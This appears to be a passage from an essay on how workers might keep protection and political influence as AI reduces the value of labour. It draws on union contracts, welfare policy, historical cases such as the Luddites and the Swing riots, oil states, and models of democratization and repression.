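Singapore both promotes AI and supports workers. It committed about S$1 billion over five years to its national AI strategy and heavily subsidises courses for adults. Since April 2025 it has also paid some people who lose their jobs up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for work. Claimants must have earned no more than S$5,000 a month on average and worked for at least six of the previous 12 months. These rules exclude many software developers, who earn too much, and graduates with no work record.

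The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959 and has close ties to the main union federation, so strong electoral competition and independent unions cannot easily explain the government's support for workers. A government may support workers because it wants people to accept new technology, which gives it a reason to help them adapt but not to slow the technology down.

### Union contracts as a second route

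Workers can also win protection without legislation, by bargaining with employers. When Hollywood writers asked for limits on AI in 2023, the studios rejected their proposal and offered annual meetings about the technology, according to National Law Review's *Automating Entertainment* (2023). The writers went on strike for 148 days and won binding terms, which the Writers Guild of America's summary compares with the studios' earlier offer (WGA, 2023).

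Under the contract, AI can't count as a writer. A studio can use it to generate a screenplay, but can't then pay a person the lower rewrite fee to revise it, because that person counts as the first writer. A studio also can't require writers to use AI, and must tell them if it gives them AI-generated material (WGA, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The writers' new contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps these terms. It also requires studios to notify the union if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss payment, but the contract doesn't guarantee any. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reports that the studios didn't want to set a payment.

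The AI terms protect writers' pay and credits better than they protect the number of jobs, because a studio that makes fewer programmes needs fewer writers whatever its AI terms are. In its own summary, the union says that contraction in the industry has cut jobs and strained its health fund (WGA, 2026).

Actors got a new four-year contract in June 2026 without a strike. Producers can use an AI performer only if it brings "significant additional value" over a live actor or a digital capture of one, according to WGAU's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026). Union leaders expect this rule to keep AI performers rare, but a producer and an arbitrator might disagree about what counts as significant.

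Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have some of the strictest contract terms on automation. They struck for three days in October 2024, and their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), ratified a contract in February 2025 with nearly 99% support, according to the ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025). The contract runs until September 2030. The text published by USMX, the employers' alliance, bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, as well as terminals and cargo-handling equipment that work without any human interaction.

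For other new technology that affects staffing, an employer must follow a set procedure before buying it:

1. The employer notifies the union and has 120 days to negotiate staffing with the local branches.
2. If they fail to agree, a joint national committee has 30 days to settle what remains.
3. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding.

An operator that breaks the rules has to pay $10,000 a day into a local fund for workers. If it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union can withhold labour.

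Supply Chain Dive reported that the union's previous contract, agreed in 2018, also banned full automation. Since 1960, employers have paid the union a royalty on containers that its members don't pack or unpack, and they now pay $2 a ton towards extra wages and another $1 towards healthcare. Dockworkers therefore still get a share of the savings from containers, which eliminated much of their work.

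Organised workers don't always choose to restrict automation. In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union accepted machinery in return for pensions and job guarantees. The contract quoted in PMA's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025) bars the union from interfering with employers' right to introduce labour-saving devices.

#### Why few Americans can do this

The East and Gulf coast union represents roughly 85,000 longshore workers (Supply Chain Dive, 2025), or about one in 2,000 American workers. A strike by them can close half the country's coastline to container ships. Software developers are far more numerous but have much less leverage, because most have no union and their employers can often send the work elsewhere.

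Only about 12% of American workers have their pay set by collective bargaining, compared with 84% in Denmark. Most American unions also bargain with one employer at a time. If one software firm agrees to keep all its junior developers, a rival without such an agreement can cut its costs and charge less. Hollywood and the ports largely avoid this problem because the main employers bargain together. American employers can also permanently replace workers who strike over pay or conditions, which makes it risky for a new union to strike over AI.

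### Whether benefits reduce support for populists

If welfare states make economic change easier to accept, the link between automation and votes for the populist right should be weaker in countries where governments compensate workers more generously. Jane Gingrich tested this in 2019.

IFOW's *Did state responses to automation matter for voters?* reports that benefits had little effect on how people exposed to automation voted. Gingrich argues that losing income to automation tends to move people to the left, while losing status tends to move them to the populist right. Benefits replace only the lost income. Gingrich favors creating new economic winners instead of just compensating the losers.

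This fits Kurer's evidence that the shift to the right comes before workers lose their jobs. Large welfare states have not kept the radical right small either. The Danish People's Party won 21% of the vote in 2015 and the Sweden Democrats about 20% in 2022, though immigration was central to both parties' appeal.

National comparisons could still miss some of the effect. A country's spending is a poor measure of what any one worker expects to get, and governments may spend more where discontent is already high. Margalit's American study, by contrast, linked votes to the share of applicants whom the government denied help. Voters may care more about whether help reaches people they know than about how much the country spends.

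### Insiders and outsiders

Unions and left-wing parties may also protect some workers better than others. The political scientist David Rueda divides workers into insiders, who have secure jobs, and outsiders, who are unemployed or in insecure work. Insiders mainly want rules that make them hard to dismiss. Outsiders gain more from job creation, placement and training, which insiders have to help pay for. In *Insider–Outsider Politics in Industrialized Democracies* (2005), Rueda found that left-wing governments were associated with stronger protection against dismissal, but not with more spending on placement and training.

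The graduate who was never hired is an outsider in this sense, and some forms of protection could make the graduate's position worse. Suppose a firm with 40 developers promises its union not to lay anyone off because of AI, and 5% of its developers leave each year. If the firm keeps its promise but doesn't replace those who leave, after ten years it will have about 24 developers (40 × 0.95¹⁰) and will have hired no graduates. Something similar seems to have happened when German firms adopted robots.

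A staffing rule works differently because it protects the post as well as the person. If the firm had to keep 40 developers, it would hire about two every year. The dockworkers' contract requires at least one operator per yard crane when a terminal is serving trucks and ships at the same time, and the writers' contract requires some series to employ two writers during production. When someone in one of these posts retires, the employer has to replace them, though it can still close the terminal or cancel the series.

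High wages negotiated by unions can also shut out beginners. In Denmark, the negotiated minimum wage rises sharply when workers turn 18, and average pay goes up by about 40%. Kreiner and Svarer report that a third of those in work lose their jobs at that point, and that employment takes two years to recover. These are teenagers in low-paid jobs, so the effect on graduates is probably smaller. But AI could make it worse by doing the simple tasks that once made a trainee worth the wage.

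Denmark's easy hiring and firing may also help outsiders. According to IZA World of Labor, high job turnover limited youth unemployment there after the financial crisis. But this flexibility helps less where firms respond to AI by not hiring, as small Danish firms that adopted it have done.

Sweden's system depends more on work history. Its coaching appears to have helped workers under 25 most, but they needed a year's employment to get it. In 2022 Sweden also introduced a generous state-funded study grant as part of a deal that loosened dismissal rules. Applicants generally need eight years of work and must be at least 27, so the grant could help the developer retrain but not the graduate.

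Of the countries here, Denmark is the most likely to help the graduate directly, at least while they look for a first job. But in 2022 its Social Democratic government agreed with other parties to cut new graduates' benefits and reduce the time they could claim them from two years to one. The same agreement raised benefits in the first three months of unemployment for people with a steady work record.

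## Whether workers keep political influence if their labour loses value

Some researchers expect that if AI makes human labour much less valuable, most people will be able to vote but not to strike. Workers could then win protection in the next few years and lose it later, even though they still had the vote. Unemployed Danish graduates could vote but not strike when their government cut their benefits in 2022, though the government may just have wanted them to find work sooner.

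### The argument from lost leverage

The pessimistic argument has four steps.

1. Governments and business owners make concessions to people whose work, taxes or obedience they need.
2. Advanced AI reduces that need.
3. Votes alone don't make up for the lost leverage.
4. Protection therefore erodes, even in countries that go on holding elections.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the first two steps in detail. States have depended on their citizens to run the economy, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gave governments a reason to educate people and extend their rights. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI did most of the work, produced most of the tax revenue and replaced many of the soldiers, governments would depend less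 on their citizens in all these ways at once.

For the third step, Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue while politicians increasingly relied on AI to write and interpret laws that few citizens understood. In *AI's Economic Peril* (2023), Bell and Korinek describe a feedback loop in which inequality weakens democracy, for example by giving the rich more influence, and a weaker democracy then does less to reduce inequality.

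The second step is a forecast, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption seems reasonable for work done on a computer, but governments will still need nurses, builders and soldiers until robots can replace them. No country has yet lost its need for human labour, so the best available evidence comes from groups that had either economic value or the vote, but not both.

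### Why elites extended the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) concluded in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that rich elites in the nineteenth century gave the vote to people who would then tax them because the elites feared revolution and had no other believable way to promise to share their wealth. People have little reason to trust a promise made during a crisis if the elite can break it once the crisis is over. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) cites this commitment problem as a reason harmful political institutions can last so long.

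Suppose workers will call off an uprising only if they expect to receive at least $60 a year on average from then on. The elite can afford up to $100 a year, but it will pay only in years when an uprising is possible. If an uprising is possible in four years out of five, workers can expect up to $80 a year, and they accept. If it is possible in only one year out of five, they can expect at most $20 a year, so the elite has to offer them the vote, which lets them tax the rich every year.

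In this theory, a group whose power is temporary most needs a lasting institution, such as the vote, and may be able to get one. A group that can often threaten revolt needs the vote less, because the elite has to keep paying it. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

But their model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once it is granted. Southern US states took it away from Black citizens after the 1870s. In Louisiana, the value of Black workers' labour did not protect their right to vote. The state's farms depended on them, but the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

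The theory also concerns the threat of revolt, which is distinct from the value of labour because people without jobs can still riot. AI would undermine this source of influence mainly by helping governments watch people and suppress unrest.

### Workers who had no vote

The Luddites were skilled English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Many objected less to the machines than to employers who used them to make cheap goods with untrained workers. Their work was valuable, but few of them could vote. Parliament repealed old rules protecting the wool trades in 1809 and ended compulsory apprenticeships in 1814. In between, it made breaking a knitting frame punishable by death, and the government sent as many as 12,000 troops to the affected areas.

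English farm labourers were in a weaker position when they rose up in the Swing riots of 1830. Threshing grain by hand had provided up to half of their winter income, and a horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compared 9,674 parishes and found riots in 26.1% of those with threshing machines and 13.6% of those without.

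Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared riots, so Caprettini and Voth also used soil type as an instrument for machine adoption. Heavy clay soils favoured wheat, the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably. This method confirmed that machines caused riots, but it estimated over six extra riots per machine, more than 16 times the effect found by the simple comparison. Newspaper advertisements and farm surveys recorded only some of the machines, which would make the simple estimate too low, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

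Riots were less common near manufacturing centres, where labourers could find other work, and machines led to more riots where landowners had enclosed common land. This suggests that AI would cause less unrest if displaced workers had other ways to make a living.

The riots did have political effects. Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, found that in the 1831 election, constituencies with more riots nearby moved towards candidates who favoured parliamentary reform. By their lowest estimate, the riots explain about half of the reformers' gains. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act in 1832.

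But the Act gave the vote to better-off householders and tenants, not to the labourers who had rioted. Many farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884. Both main parliamentary factions supported putting down the riots by force, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities commuted most of them. Violence may also have mattered less than peaceful campaigning. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), Aidt and Franck studied the Commons vote of March 1831, which the reformers won by 302 to 301. They found that peaceful agitation played an important part, and that violent unrest influenced members of Parliament only when it happened in towns.

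The labourers' riots may have slowed the spread of machines. An early version of Caprettini and Voth's study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas with riots. The abstract of the published version doesn't repeat this finding.

### Voters who do no paid work

Pensioners are the best counterexample to the third step. Most do no paid work and so can't strike, but they win very large transfers. Social Security, the American public pension scheme, pays out more than $1.5 trillion a year, including benefits for disabled workers and survivors. In 2005 President George W. Bush tried to move part of it into private accounts. His party controlled both houses of Congress, but the plan never came to a vote. In Britain, governments have promised since 2010 to raise the state pension each year by the highest of price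 inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5%.

Pensioners vote in large numbers. About three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24. Pensioners also have allies among younger people, because nearly everyone expects to grow old and, without pensions, working people might have to support their own parents.

Other people without jobs have done much worse than retirees. In 1996 Congress ended the federal guarantee of cash help for poor families with children. The parents could vote too, but there were fewer of them, they voted less and the public had less sympathy for them. People displaced by AI could resemble either group. If displacement is widespread, most voters may see the benefits as something they or their children will need, as they do with pensions. A graduate with no record of contributions is in a weaker position than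 someone who has paid into Social Security for 40 years.

Pensioners live in countries that still need their other citizens. A government that ignored election results would face strikes, unpaid taxes and perhaps disobedient soldiers, and that risk protects pensioners' votes as well as everyone else's. Pensioners' influence is therefore strong evidence that a group can keep political power without economic leverage in a working democracy, but much weaker evidence that a democracy would keep working if almost everyone lost that leverage.

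### States that live on oil

Oil-rich governments offer some evidence on whether workers would keep their political influence, because these governments can raise money without taxing many people. Drago and Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments funded by AI would likewise have little reason to invest in their citizens. They expect the problem to be worse with AI, because oil runs out and governments still need people to manage it.

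Oil states differ greatly in how they treat their citizens. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and in each the same autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, and otherwise tend to keep the money.

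*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore overstates its case by including Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Citizens of an oil state can live comfortably with little say in how it is run. But a later ruler can withdraw the benefits they receive, and Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would still restrain a state with AI surveillance and armed drones.

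Norway has invested its oil money in a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Decades before it found oil, it was already a stable democracy, and it had capable officials and little corruption. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

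Alaska was also a democracy before its oil boom. Its voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to save part of the oil revenue in a fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The constitution protects the fund but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for that year's payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

Being a democracy before becoming wealthy therefore seems to help a great deal, and most of the countries now leading in AI adoption, though not China, are already democracies. But neither case shows what happens when labour loses its value. Oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue. Most Norwegians still work, pay taxes and can strike, so their government has always needed them.

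### If labour's share fell from 60% to 20%

Suppose that AI doubles a country's income but cuts total wages by a third, and that five AI firms earn most of the profits. The government taxes all income at 25%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Income of capital owners | 40 | 160 |
| Part of this earned by the five AI firms | 0 | 120 |
| Tax revenue | 25 | 50 |
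| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 20% |
| Share of revenue from the five AI firms | 0% | 60% |

#### Strikes

Before the change, a general strike stops almost all production. If the table shows one day's income, owners lose 100 in output and save 60 in wages, so each day of the strike costs them 40. Suppose that after the change AI can keep producing without people. A strike then stops only the 40 of output that people produce, and it costs owners nothing because they save 40 in wages.

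But if people still do some essential step, such as repairing the power supply, a strike could stop all 200 of output. Owners would lose 160 a day, four times as much as before. Labour's share of income is therefore a poor guide to the power of strikes. A small group of irreplaceable workers might gain leverage, as dockworkers have, while everyone else loses it. It is unclear whether such a group would use its power to help displaced workers such as software developers.

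#### The tax base

Workers' income after tax falls from 45 to 30. The government could make up the whole loss by paying them 15, or 7.5% of national income. Without raising any tax rate, it would still have 35 left for everything else, compared with 25 before. The strongest reason for optimism is that a rich society could protect workers at little cost to owners, who would still be far better off than before.

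Workers would then get a third of their income from the government. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this dependence because citizens who rely on the government for money may be afraid to oppose it. When the government relies on taxes from its citizens, it has to keep their cooperation.

#### The firms' bargaining power

Each of the five firms provides 12% of government revenue on average. If one of them moved half its taxable profits abroad, the government would lose 6% of its revenue, which is manageable. If all five did so, revenue would fall from 50 to 35. After paying workers 15, the government would have 20 left, less than it started with. Five chief executives could easily coordinate such a threat, which millions of wage earners could never do.

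Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI firms to pay for a basic income could fall behind countries that didn't. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that the concentration of capital in AI has already given technology companies more reason to influence regulation.

Governments would have leverage too. Data centres need land, electricity and permits, and they are hard to move. A government can also tax what firms sell to local customers, wherever the firms report their profits. Firms would probably pay to keep selling in a large market like the US or the EU, but a small country would find it harder to make them pay.

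#### Whether owners would still accept democracy

In *Automation and Repression*, Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) model a more extreme danger, that automation could lead the state to repress workers. In the main version of their model, the state acts for capital owners, and inequality makes workers more likely to revolt. The state can prevent revolt by sharing income or by repression. Sharing costs more as automation advances, while repression takes a fixed share of output. The state in a highly automated economy therefore tends to choose repression, unless the threat of revolt is weak enough to buy off cheaply or repression is very expensive. The result holds even when firms can create new kinds of work for people.

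They then suppose that the country starts as a democracy, where workers tax owners as heavily as they can. For example, if national income is $100 and the tax rate is 40%, owners who receive $40 before tax keep $24. If seizing power and holding it by force would cost them $20, with a 5% chance of failing and losing everything, a coup is worth only $19 on average ((40 − 20) × 0.95), so they put up with democracy. If their share rises to $80, democracy leaves them $48 and a coup is worth $57, so they prefer a coup. A 25% tax would leave them $60, so they would still narrowly prefer democracy.

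In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the threat of revolt led elites to grant the vote partly because they did not have the option of repression. Adding that option, as the newer model does, makes the prediction much darker. But the newer model treats owners as a single group, although AI companies fought each other in the 2026 elections. It also leaves out judges who might rule against a coup and soldiers who might refuse to take part, and many owners would be horrified by the idea. The model is better evidence of owners' incentives than of what will happen. Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI surveillance could make repression easier, which would strengthen those incentives.

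### Protections that could outlast leverage

Optimists can reply that workers don't need permanent leverage if they use it to set up institutions that are hard to remove. Elections are the most important of these. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites estimates that each extra percentage point of unemployment reduces the vote share of the president's party by about one point. Voters also react when people around them lose work, so job losses can affect the votes of many people who weren't displaced. These estimates come from ordinary recessions, though, and voters might behave differently in a booming economy.

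Courts can enforce rights against a hostile government if officials obey their rulings. But they can enforce only rights that the law grants. When Alaskans lost half their dividend, the courts could not restore it because the law did not guarantee the payment.

Public ownership could solve part of the tax problem. In the example, the five AI firms have 90 left after tax. If the public owned a quarter of their shares, its part of the profits would be 22.5, more than the 15 needed to make up workers' losses. Firms could not avoid this by moving profits abroad, because shareholders own a company's profits wherever it reports them. A future government could still sell the shares or spend the money on something else. Shares given directly to citizens would be harder to take back, but some people would sell theirs cheaply.

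OpenAI itself has suggested a public wealth fund. Free Systems doubts that such offers will lead to a lasting settlement, because major American social reforms came out of conflict. President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, for example, followed strikes and pressure from more radical movements. The commitment problem also applies here, because a company can withdraw an offer it made voluntarily.

### Why the order of events matters

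Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests that workers with strong but fading leverage should ask for lasting institutions instead of one-off payments. Suppose workers' leverage disappears in 2035. If a country sets up a public stake in AI firms in 2030, owners would have to overturn an arrangement that already benefits millions of people. If it waits until 2040, workers would have to persuade owners to give up something new, with only their votes to support them.

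The same applies to taxes. The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* describes a standard objection to Acemoglu and Robinson, which is that states couldn't redistribute much before they extended the vote because they lacked the means to tax. Elites had a reason to keep states from gaining those means. Modern governments can tax wages easily but have little experience of taxing AI, and firms that expect to pay such a tax have the same reason to resist it. *Position* therefore argues that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so.

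Governments rarely act that early, however. Free Systems expects a real backlash only when American unemployment has risen by at least two percentage points and the public blames AI. The two-point figure is the author's guess. A rise of that size from the November 2026 rate of 4.0% would mean about 3.4 million more unemployed people. The best opportunity for workers may therefore come after job losses are large enough to anger voters, but before employers and governments can manage without most people. This period could last decades if AI spreads slowly, but if AI spreads very fast, it could be shorter than the time Congress usually takes to pass a major law.

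### Which observations would favour either side

The useful evidence is what happens to people without leverage as the labour share falls. The fall alone would not settle the argument, because both sides expect protection to be possible at first. The evidence would favour the optimists if benefits for people who don't work kept pace with national income, and the pessimists if benefits fell behind in several established democracies and stayed low even after voters elected parties that had promised to restore them.

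Strikes should give an earlier signal. If employers increasingly use AI to keep operating through long strikes, workers are losing leverage, whatever the wage statistics show. It would also be worrying if governments that relied heavily on a few AI firms repeatedly cut taxes on those firms after they threatened to leave.

Social Security could provide a clear test in the United States. It relies mainly on a wage tax, and its main trust fund is due to run out in the early 2030s. Congress will then have to find more money or let benefits fall automatically. If AI is shrinking wages' share of income by then, the funding gap will be larger, and Congress could fill it by taxing profits. Pensioners are the voters best placed to win without economic leverage, so if even they lose, displaced workers can expect to do worse.
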